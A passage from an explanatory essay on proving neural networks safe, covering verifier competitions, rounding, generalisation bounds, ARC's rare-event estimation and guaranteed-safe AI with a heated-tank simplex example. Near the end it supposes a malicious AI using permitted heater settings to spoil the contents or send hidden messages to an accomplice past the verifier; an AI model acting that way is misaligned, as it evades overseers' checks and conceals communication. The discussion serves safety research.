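| Tiny ImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, the largest network. Those properties allowed changes to anything from a single pixel value to all 150,528 of them. The vision transformers were nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems went unsolved.

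The best example of a proof about something other than small changes to an image comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another one. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "turn hard left", and gives the one with the lowest score. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this rule as a few inequalities on the inputs and outputs, and a proof of it covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges.

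Early verifiers took anywhere from seconds to days on these problems and failed to finish some of them. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. Premise 3 is correct for networks like these, since proof gives assurance about situations nobody has tested. Verification also exposes faults. In 47 cases, the tool could identify a situation in which the network broke the rule.

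### Wrong answers and rounding

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition lost points for wrong results. Agate had 955 wrong results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one. The published totals combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs. An invalid counterexample is a false alarm that anyone can expose by running the network on that input, but a false proof may put a dangerous system into use.

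False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers can reject one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or they already know the answer. SobolBox, for example, reports that a property holds when its samples and searches find no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, yet the organisers marked only two of its 561 answers as wrong. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well, though ACT may be better at these problems.

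The organisers included two sets of problems to test soundness, one with hidden counterexamples and another made from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, they want tools to supply a certificate with every proof. Certificates would matter even more for tools such as Vibecheck, which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote for its developers over two months. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong results.

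Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because most verification theory assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store enough digits. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different machines may add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs.

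Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted "counterexample" from just outside the permitted inputs. The 2026 rules require inputs to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program also rounds. Rounding errors are manageable when a network satisfies its property by a wide margin. A verifier can also include them in its bounds, as PyRAT, another entrant, does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

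### The distance to language models

Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition.

Memory is one obstacle, because standard verifiers keep the weights, and the matrices they use to calculate bounds, on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models across several GPUs. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a test network, but it forced the verifier to use intervals in places, which caused the enormous loss of precision described above. Dividing only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak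 memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

With branch and bound, however, dividing the weights barely helped, because the verifier has to store adjustable slopes for the neurons in every case it is considering. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Larger computers will help, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain a function that is awkward to bound. Their attention layers calculate a score sⱼ for each earlier token and turn the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

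aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The layer then takes a weighted average of values attached to the tokens. Every weight depends on every score, so a loose bound on one score loosens the bounds on all the weights.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. It finds the smallest possible weighted average when each score can lie anywhere within a known range. For example, with values 0 and 1 and both scores between −1 and 1, the smallest average is about 0.12, which occurs when the score for the 0 is at its highest and the score for the 1 is at its lowest. In general, each score should be at one end of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. But the best combination always sets the scores for the smallest values, up to some cut-off, to their highest and the rest to their lowest. Once the verifier has sorted the values,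 it needs to try only K + 1 cut-offs, or 129 for 128 tokens.

On small models that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20% to 78%. On models that recognise all ten digits, with the same permitted change, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only the range of each score can do better, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores depend on one another. Their experiments covered models with a single attention block, whereas language models stack dozens.

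The number of possible inputs also makes language models hard to verify. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier which only observes outputs would, in the worst case, have to try all of them. They argue that verification needs sets of prompts with a structure that a proof can use, and propose converting transformers into weighted automata, which are simpler machines with a finite number of states and well-understood mathematics.

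The construction covers one-layer transformers and produces an approximation. It still suffers from the combinatorial explosion it was meant to avoid, because it builds a table of the model's output for every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The construction may still be useful for small vocabularies.

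### What the proofs are about

Nearly all of these results concern either local robustness or rules that relate a few measurable inputs to a few outputs. Some of these rules are important. For example, one set of problems in the competition concerns networks that predict when an aircraft part will wear out, and another concerns whether a controller will return a drone to a stable position. Nazeri and colleagues note that verification research on transformers has also focused on robustness.

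No verifier has proved that a language model is honest or harmless, and faster verifiers alone would not make this possible. The property to be proved has to be a precise condition on the network's output, which for a language model is a list of probabilities for the next token. An engineer can write "the probability of this token is below 1%" as a formula, but nobody has written one that separates harmful answers from harmless ones in general, since the same instructions may help a chemist or a poisoner. Honesty is even harder to specify, because it depends on what the model represents as true as well as on what it outputs.

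The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much is lost when researchers try to express such a goal formally. The classifiers must recognise when a user is asking for medical advice or asking whether a chatbot is human. The researchers took example sentences, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box that contained the points for its variations. P is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

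The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But many points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. A box may also leave out an ordinary rephrasing that the researchers didn't generate. The proofs don't cover the model that turned the sentence into numbers, or the chatbot's answer. Such a classifier could still be useful as a filter, and developers can enforce some rules from outside a language model without proving anything about its weights.

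### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can train a network so that a verifier will succeed on it, although Premise 2 contrasts end-to-end training with proof. Ordinary training reduces the loss on each example. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the loss under any permitted change to that example. The computer calculates this bound with intervals or a similar method. Gradient descent then moves the weights towards values for which even crude bounds are tight enough for the proof. The network is still trained end to end, and nobody has to understand how it works.

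The cost is accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method that mixes the interval bound with the loss on deliberately disturbed images. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for four of them:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct with a robustness proof | No verdict |
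|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ordinary networks label more than 95% of them correctly. A network trained to be provably robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255 has proofs for about a third of the images, but it mislabels more than 40% of unaltered images. This would be a poor trade-off for most uses, though a developer might accept it where an attacker can alter the input and the system can pass doubtful cases to a person.

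The two networks at 2/255 show that the verifier can limit how many images are proved robust. The wide network was proved robust on fewer images, but the verifier also ran out of time on more than twice as many images as it did for the other network. If all the unresolved images are robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the other on 72.6%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two.

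It is unclear whether this approach can work for language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue against a related approach, which limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Attention often has to make sharp choices, such as picking one word out of a long passage, and a limit strict enough to give useful guarantees would prevent this. Robustness to small changes is also not always desirable for text, because a single word such as "not" should sometimes change an answer completely. Certified training has worked best for small controllers and classifiers, such as Ghalan and colleagues' steering network.

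### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The methods so far treat the weights as numbers in a calculation. Someone who knows how a network solves its task may be able to prove the same property with much less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, what algorithm it has learned.

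Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, a computer can establish a network's exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This counts as a proof, but a very long one, and each extra number makes it 64 times longer.

The researchers found that the network attends most to the largest number and copies the number it attends to into its answer. A proof can follow the same steps, checking first that larger numbers get higher attention scores than smaller ones, and by how much, and then that copying works for each number. Most of these checks involve one or two numbers at a time, so there are thousands of them instead of millions. The result is a lower limit on accuracy, which is usually below the true figure because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

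Across 102 ways of constructing such proofs and 151 trained models, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. This is some of the best evidence for the view behind premise 5, that better theory would make trained systems easier to verify. Researchers can also use such proofs to test their explanations of a network, since a proof based on a mistaken or incomplete explanation will fail or give a poor limit.

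The main difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in trained weights that serve no apparent purpose. In normal use they mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that and has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction. These allowances compound from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer models. For a language model with dozens of layers, the proven limit might be too loose to be useful even if the model's mechanism were clear.

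*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend a more modest kind of proof to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. Researchers often observe what a part of the model attends to on one input, and the paper's method checks whether the finding holds for every input within a small distance. In a test on five text samples, it certified 48% of one type of query in GPT-2's second layer at a distance of 0.001, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, an existing verification method. Such a certificate makes an observation about attention more reliable, but it covers only tiny changes to the model's numerical input and does not limit what GPT-2 will write.

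## Would a theory of deep learning supply the missing assurance?

Researchers could write shorter proofs about one small network, which finds the largest of four numbers, because they understood how it works. Supporters of premise 5 hope for a theory of how training shapes any network, so that engineers could calculate how a new one will behave much as they calculate the load a beam can carry.

### Bridges and rockets

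The best precedent is bridge engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that the rate of collapse fell from about 25% per decade to under 0.4% once engineers had a better theory. Better materials and regular inspections presumably helped too, and the two figures don't show how much each factor contributed. A rate of 0.4% per decade is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within a factor of five of the rate Sifakis demands of critical systems. Engineers calculate the stresses and add a margin for whatever the calculation leaves out, and they reached this rate without proving that any bridge would stand.

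Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a theory of how networks generalise might let testers extrapolate from a limited set of test conditions to a broader one, which the rule of three can't do.

Kutyniok divides a network's error into three parts: the error that the chosen design would have even with the best weights, the error added when training fails to find those weights, and the extra error on new examples compared with training examples. Upper bounds on all three would give an upper bound on the total error, which engineers already have for many numerical methods. Mathematicians know most about the first part. The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But it only shows that good weights exist, and training may not find them. Kutyniok reports that researchers have found error bounds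 for new examples in many settings, though often specialised ones.

Another school thinks the missing theory is about goals and reasoning more than about networks. Its research programme, agent foundations, studies idealised agents, including what it would mean for one to keep its goals while redesigning itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the programme in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people want to send a rocket to the moon but have neither calculus nor Newton's laws. One character works on how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The problem has no practical use, but until somebody can solve it, nobody understands what aiming at the moon involves, and a more powerful rocket won't help. By analogy, until people can say what it means for a machine to want what its makers intended, they have no specification to verify it against.

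Others expect the concepts to come from experiment. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that aeroplanes, developed partly by trial and error, motivated aerodynamic theory. Many laws of physics, including Kepler's and Ohm's, were regularities in data before anyone could explain them. Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, writes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work. He doubts that watching today's methods break down will suggest better ones, and he leads a theoretical project himself.

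History supports the experimenters' view of where concepts come from. It offers less reassurance about safety in the meantime, because a quarter of those bridges fell while the theory was still being developed.

### The classical bound

Learning theory already has a formula for how far a system's true error rate can exceed its error rate on the training examples. Suppose a developer fixes a network before seeing any data and then tries it on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than g is at most

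e^(−2ng²)

Training breaks the condition that the network is fixed in advance, because it selects a network that does well on those very examples. The classical remedy is to allow for every network that training could have selected. If there are |H| of them, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by more than g is at most

|H| · e^(−2ng²)

Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for g gives the finite-class bound:

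g = √((ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − d, the gap is no larger than this, whichever network training picks.

A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 16 billion bits, so |H| is 2 to the power of 16 billion and ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. With a billion training examples, g is √(11.1/2), or about 2.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing, and researchers call such bounds vacuous. The choice of d hardly matters, because 95% confidence adds only 3 to the 11.1 billion. Reducing g to 0.01 would take about 55 trillion independent examples.

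Real networks do far better on new data than this suggests, and one explanation is that training tends to find simple ones. To account for simplicity in the formula, a theorist can give networks with short descriptions larger shares of the permitted error d, instead of dividing it equally, as long as the shares are fixed before training. The length of the chosen network's description then replaces ln|H|. If the 2-gigabyte, billion-parameter network could be compressed to 12.5 megabytes, the gap would be at most 0.19.

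### Bounds for language models

That example needs 160-fold compression, which is close to what early researchers had to attempt. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the words of a document depend on one another, so the independent examples have to be whole documents, and a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) still produced the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, by compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used mathematics that allows each token to depend on earlier ones, so it could count tokens instead of documents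 and obtain informative bounds for models in practical use, with up to 70 billion parameters.

These bounds concern the loss on the next token. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss is −ln p, in units called nats. Finzi and colleagues bound the gap between the average loss on training text and the expected loss by

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, C is the length of the model's description (in nats) per training token, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and q is the loss added by storing the weights with fewer digits. In their typical case, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model has 20 training tokens per parameter, and each parameter takes 3 bits. C is then about 0.1 and the gap is at most about 1.8 nats.

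*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity differently, by counting the features that a tool for analysing a model's internal activity detects in use, and gives bounds for two small models. The table converts the losses from both papers into the typical probability that a model gives to the right token.

| Model | Measured | Guaranteed by the bound | Random guessing |
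|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case in Finzi and colleagues | 1 in 7 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Gemma-2B | 1 in 86 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 260,000 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 in 165 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The guarantee for GPT-2 is not much better than guessing, and it disappears when the researchers use 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000.

A stronger bound requires a shorter description of the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides one by describing how to retrain the network instead of listing its weights. A "student" network generates candidate training texts using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A "teacher" network, which has trained on real data, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. The list of picks is a complete description of the finished student. Each pick takes few bits to record when the two networks nearly agree, however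 many parameters they have.

For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter, and larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Using one bit instead of three would reduce the gap in Finzi and colleagues' typical case from 1.8 nats to about 0.7, which would raise the guaranteed probability from 1 in 45 to about 1 in 15. The guarantee applies to the student model, because that is the model being described. The method also correctly predicts that a model will gradually overfit if it trains repeatedly on the same text.

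This is progress in explaining why language models work on text they have never seen, but it provides little assurance that a developer couldn't get more easily by testing the model. For a network fixed before the test, |H| is 1, so with a million fresh, independent examples, the classical formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.12 percentage points above the measured one.

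The bounds also limit the wrong quantity for safety, the average loss when a model predicts text like its training data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the quality of what the model writes may be more relevant. None of these bounds carries over to a different distribution, though Dalrymple and colleagues hoped a theory of generalisation would.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think researchers in the classical tradition asked the wrong kind of question. They propose a "learning mechanics", which would predict the main measurable features of training the way physics predicts the pressure of a gas. They don't claim to have such a theory yet, but they see five signs that one is emerging.

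Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, if they remove the max(0, …) step from every neuron, they can sometimes write down the whole course of training. Such a network learns stronger patterns in its data before weaker ones, as real networks often do.

Networks also become simpler as the number of neurons per layer approaches infinity, because mathematicians can describe the neurons collectively instead of individually. Training then either barely changes the network's internal features or reshapes them, depending on how the initial weights scale with width. Networks of ordinary size show the same two kinds of behaviour.

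A few simple laws describe large systems well. The best known are scaling laws, under which the loss falls as a power of the computation, data and parameters used. Another is that, in experiments that use all the training data at every step, the curvature of the loss typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stays there. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature k, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηk) at each step, so once k exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Researchers can now explain much of why the curvature settles near this value.

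Theory has also made some training settings easier to choose. With the right scaling rules, engineers can find the best step size on a small model and use it on a much larger one. The last sign is that different systems converge on similar solutions. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Some critics point out that researchers have sought a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are recent, the field has grown, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. They agree that a full account of language models is a long way off, but they expect theories of the parts to be useful sooner, as the rules for step size already are. Other critics say that high-level behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare the study of that behaviour to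 psychology, and interpretability, which sits between behaviour and theory, to biology. They argue that all three levels are necessary.

They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read. AI's share of the work may be growing quickly, since Christiano reports that language models can increasingly automate his organisation's technical research, but human overseers would still need a readable theory.

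Scaling laws show how much is still missing from the theory of deep learning. Engineers fit these laws to measurements, and no theory can yet reliably predict how steeply loss will fall with scale in realistic settings.

### Averages and rare failures

Learning mechanics aims more for accurate predictions of average behaviour than for rigorous worst-case bounds. Simon and colleagues list foundations for AI safety among its goals, but premise 1 is about rare failures, and averages can hide them. Suppose two models are identical except that one goes badly wrong on one prompt in a billion. Even if this adds 20 nats to its loss on that prompt, its average loss rises by only 0.00000002 nats. A theory could therefore predict average loss to six decimal places without distinguishing the two models.

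Averages are a safe guide when large departures from them practically never happen. In physics, the average density of air in a room is reliable without tracking each molecule because the molecules move almost independently. With only 100 molecules moving independently, the chance of finding them all in the left half of the room is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

A network's neurons aren't independent in this way, because training adjusts them together to produce particular results. An attacker can also search for an input where many small errors add up. To support a guarantee, a theory of average behavior would also have to describe how failures are distributed around the average, including under attack. Bridge engineers use safety margins to allow for variation in steel and traffic, but there is no known equivalent for a language model's honesty.

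So premise 5 is too broad. A successful learning mechanics might make training more predictable and interpretability more rigorous while leaving the failure rate in untested situations almost as uncertain as before. The argument specifically needs a theory of rare behaviour in particular trained networks.

### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads, is working on this directly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal. Given a model M and a detector C for catastrophic outputs, researchers want to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x, even if catastrophes are too rare to turn up in any feasible number of tests.

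The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers with a heuristic argument, a calculation that starts from the network's weights and makes reasonable assumptions where there is no proof. Its researchers call such an estimate "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory, which is to find the average score when each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

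Suppose someone scores 1,000 of 2³⁰ numbers and the scores total 40. Sampling would estimate the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04, assuming that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that each score is as likely to be +1 as −1 and is unrelated to the others. The unknown scores are then expected to average zero whatever the known ones are, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer than the sampling estimate.

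The heuristic argument depends on that presumption. Mathematicians proved long ago that the scores average out to zero in the long run. The stronger statement that they cancel about as well as independent coin tosses would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. ARC's researchers don't expect every presumption to hold, but they conjecture that whenever one fails, there is a structural reason that a better heuristic argument could include.

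Their main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a plain layered network like the one that steers the simulated Tesla, without running it on any input. The calculation is short for a single neuron. If the neuron's total follows a standard bell curve, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

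In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many nearly independent contributions, so the distribution of its total is close to a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's distribution from the previous layer's and keeps track of the most important departures from the bell curve. For a given accuracy, its running time grows in proportion to the network's width, while the running time of sampling grows with the square of the width.

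Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. For the computation that N samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling is practically useless there. (The algorithms are often slower in practice, since ARC hasn't optimised them for real hardware.)

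The method does not yet work on trained networks, which are the ones that matter. Training creates the kind of coordination between neurons that the algorithm assumes is unimportant. ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as "advice". Its researchers admit that they do not fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure. They have also done little work on realistic inputs or on defining the behaviour they want.

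Christiano describes the plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, found heuristic arguments useful but saw no results that justified basing the whole programme on them. The random-network result partly answers this objection by showing that calculation can estimate rare events better than sampling in at least one kind of network.

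Even if ARC succeeds, its result will be an estimate, not a guarantee. A wrong presumption could make the estimate far too low. But for a failure rate of one in a billion, testing alone can't give even a rough figure, so a well-supported estimate would be a large improvement.

### Limits that no theory removes

Some problems would remain even with a complete theory of learning. Kutyniok describes calculations for which no algorithm on a digital computer can guarantee a given accuracy. One is the pseudo-inverse, which for a single number x is 1/x if x isn't 0, and 0 if it is. A computer that has read a million zeros after the decimal point of x still can't tell whether the answer is 0 or enormous. Kutyniok suggests that truly reliable AI may need analogue hardware, but the theory behind this assumes exact real numbers, and physical devices have noise. This limit on digital computers matters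 less when a system's inputs have a fixed number of digits, as pixels from a camera do.

Cryptography sets another limit. ARC's researchers note that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing of practical use beyond its output on each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no theory would help an inspector who had only the finished weights. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training as it happens, and it suggests that a regulator might need access to training too.

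Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a more general impossibility result, that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define these terms. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume it is safe. It is an "AGI" if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, it has at least some chance of solving it.

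In the simplest case, a system A judges whether programs eventually stop. Someone gives it this program, called G:

```
ask A whether G stops
if A answers "yes", loop forever
otherwise, stop
```

If A answers "yes", G runs forever and A has made a false claim. A safe system therefore can't answer "yes", so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Upgrading A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program about the upgraded system. A related proof shows that the problem also arises for tasks with a time limit.

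The result depends heavily on the definitions, but a version of it holds without perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that gives probabilities and may be wrong by up to 0.25. If such a system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which the system must always abstain. Even this relaxed rule applies to each program separately, whereas engineers usually accept a small failure rate across all the cases a system encounters.

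The result depends more on the definition of AGI. That definition excludes a system that fails only on one puzzle about itself, but for yes-or-no questions about programs it admits a coin toss, which always has some chance of being right. In the simple case, where A is deterministic and always halts, the result doesn't really depend on safety, because a person can run A on G and see that its reply is wrong or missing whether or not A is safe.

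Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may allow a system to have all three properties, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. Their theorem rules out a machine that never errs and matches people on every problem people can provably solve. It doesn't rule out certifying a drone controller, or a more general system that sometimes answers "don't know".

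## Can an independent checker make an untrusted AI safe to use?

Researchers cannot yet prove things about a language model's weights, and no theory of learning yet predicts how often a trained network will fail in rare situations. One way around both problems is to check the actions an AI proposes, without needing to understand the network's inner workings. A separate program compares each proposed action with a rule and allows it only if it passes. People then have to trust the program and the rule, but not the AI.

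The guaranteed-safe framework of Dalrymple and colleagues generalizes this idea and has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically the surroundings in which the AI acts, so that one can work out the consequences of a given action. A safety specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI's proposal, or the whole AI system, against both and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

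A verifier needs a world model to check whether a self-driving car will hit anything. Without one, it can only check how the network's outputs relate to its inputs, such as how the steering angle relates to the camera image.

A world model may also be easier to write down than an explanation of the network. The rules of chess fit on a page, which is far too short to explain how to play well. Dalrymple and colleagues use this comparison to argue for modelling the AI's surroundings rather than the AI itself, though they accept that the better approach may vary by field.

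### A tank at 45 degrees

Suppose an AI controls the heater of a tank that must stay at or below 50 degrees. According to the world model, any action the AI takes raises the temperature by 0 to 3 degrees a minute. The verifier only has to calculate the worst case.

The tank is at 45 degrees, and the AI proposes a two-minute plan. After one minute the temperature could be anywhere from 45 to 48, and after two minutes anywhere from 45 to 51. Since 51 is possible, the verifier rejects the plan.

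Even if the AI meant to heat gently and would have stopped at 47, the verifier rejects the plan. Because the world model is a sound overapproximation, the verifier rejects some harmless plans as well as all the harmful ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, uses a similar temperature limit to argue that a model can be accurate without being exact. The model only has to give a correct upper bound on the temperature.

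The AI now proposes to act for one minute and then hand over to a backup controller that never heats. If nothing else warms the tank, the temperature can't rise after the handover. The worst case is then 48 degrees, so the verifier allows the plan.

A minute later the thermometer might read 46.5. Another minute of the AI could take the tank to 49.5 at most, so the AI may continue. At 47.2 the worst case would be 50.2, so the backup takes over until the tank has cooled to 47. The whole procedure comes down to one test, which the verifier repeats every minute:

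T + 3 ≤ 50

A proof that this works forever has the same form as the proof about the squaring program. Suppose the tank is at or below 50 when a minute begins.

- If it is at or below 47, the AI may act, and the tank cannot pass 50 during that minute.
- If it is above 47, the backup acts, and the temperature does not rise.

Either way, the tank is still at or below 50 when the next minute begins. So a verifier that checks only one minute ahead can protect the tank for as long as it runs.

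Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that performs well, a simple, trusted backup, and a switch that chooses between them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a British research programme, describes a "black-box" version in which the advanced controller can be anything. Before each action, the verifier must establish that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has shown that it can still reach safety. Verifiers for neural networks often give no conclusive result, but in this design that only means losing some performance, because the system stays safe under the backup.

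The verifier has to check that the backup can recover, which may be stricter than checking that the system is within its limits. Suppose the heating element can add up to 2 more degrees after it is switched off. A tank at 49 degrees is within its limit of 50, but switching off the heat may not keep it there. The test becomes T + 3 + 2 ≤ 50, so the AI may act only when the tank is at or below 45 degrees.

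The tank is an easy case because doing nothing is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. For automated driving, they suggest that the main system follow a full rulebook, while the backup follows a smaller set of core rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road. Somebody still has to build a backup that can bring the car to a safe stop from every state in which the AI is allowed to drive. Some actions, such as publishing instructions for making a weapon, have no backup because no controller can undo them.

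The framework also calls for checking the world model while the system runs. If the tank warms by 4 degrees in a minute, the model's figure of 3 was wrong and the proof no longer applies. A tank that started that minute at 45 degrees would now be at 49, which leaves time for the backup to act, but one that started at 47 would be at 51, which is too late.

The tank's proof holds regardless of the AI's abilities or goals, so even a malicious AI cannot use the heater to push the tank past 50. But the AI can still choose any settings that stay within the limit, so it could spoil the contents by keeping them cold. It could also use the heater to send a message to an accomplice who can read the thermometer. With 16 settings to choose from each minute, it could send 4 bits a minute, or about 30 characters of text an hour. To limit such messages, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes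 requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, so the paper also suggests a looser alternative, which is to cap how much information the AI's choice can carry.

### Certificates that a network can learn

The tank has one variable and one rate of change, so its verifier only needs addition. A power grid has thousands of variables that affect one another, and adding up the worst cases for each would soon give ranges too wide to be useful. Engineers instead look for a single number that measures how far the system is from where it should be.

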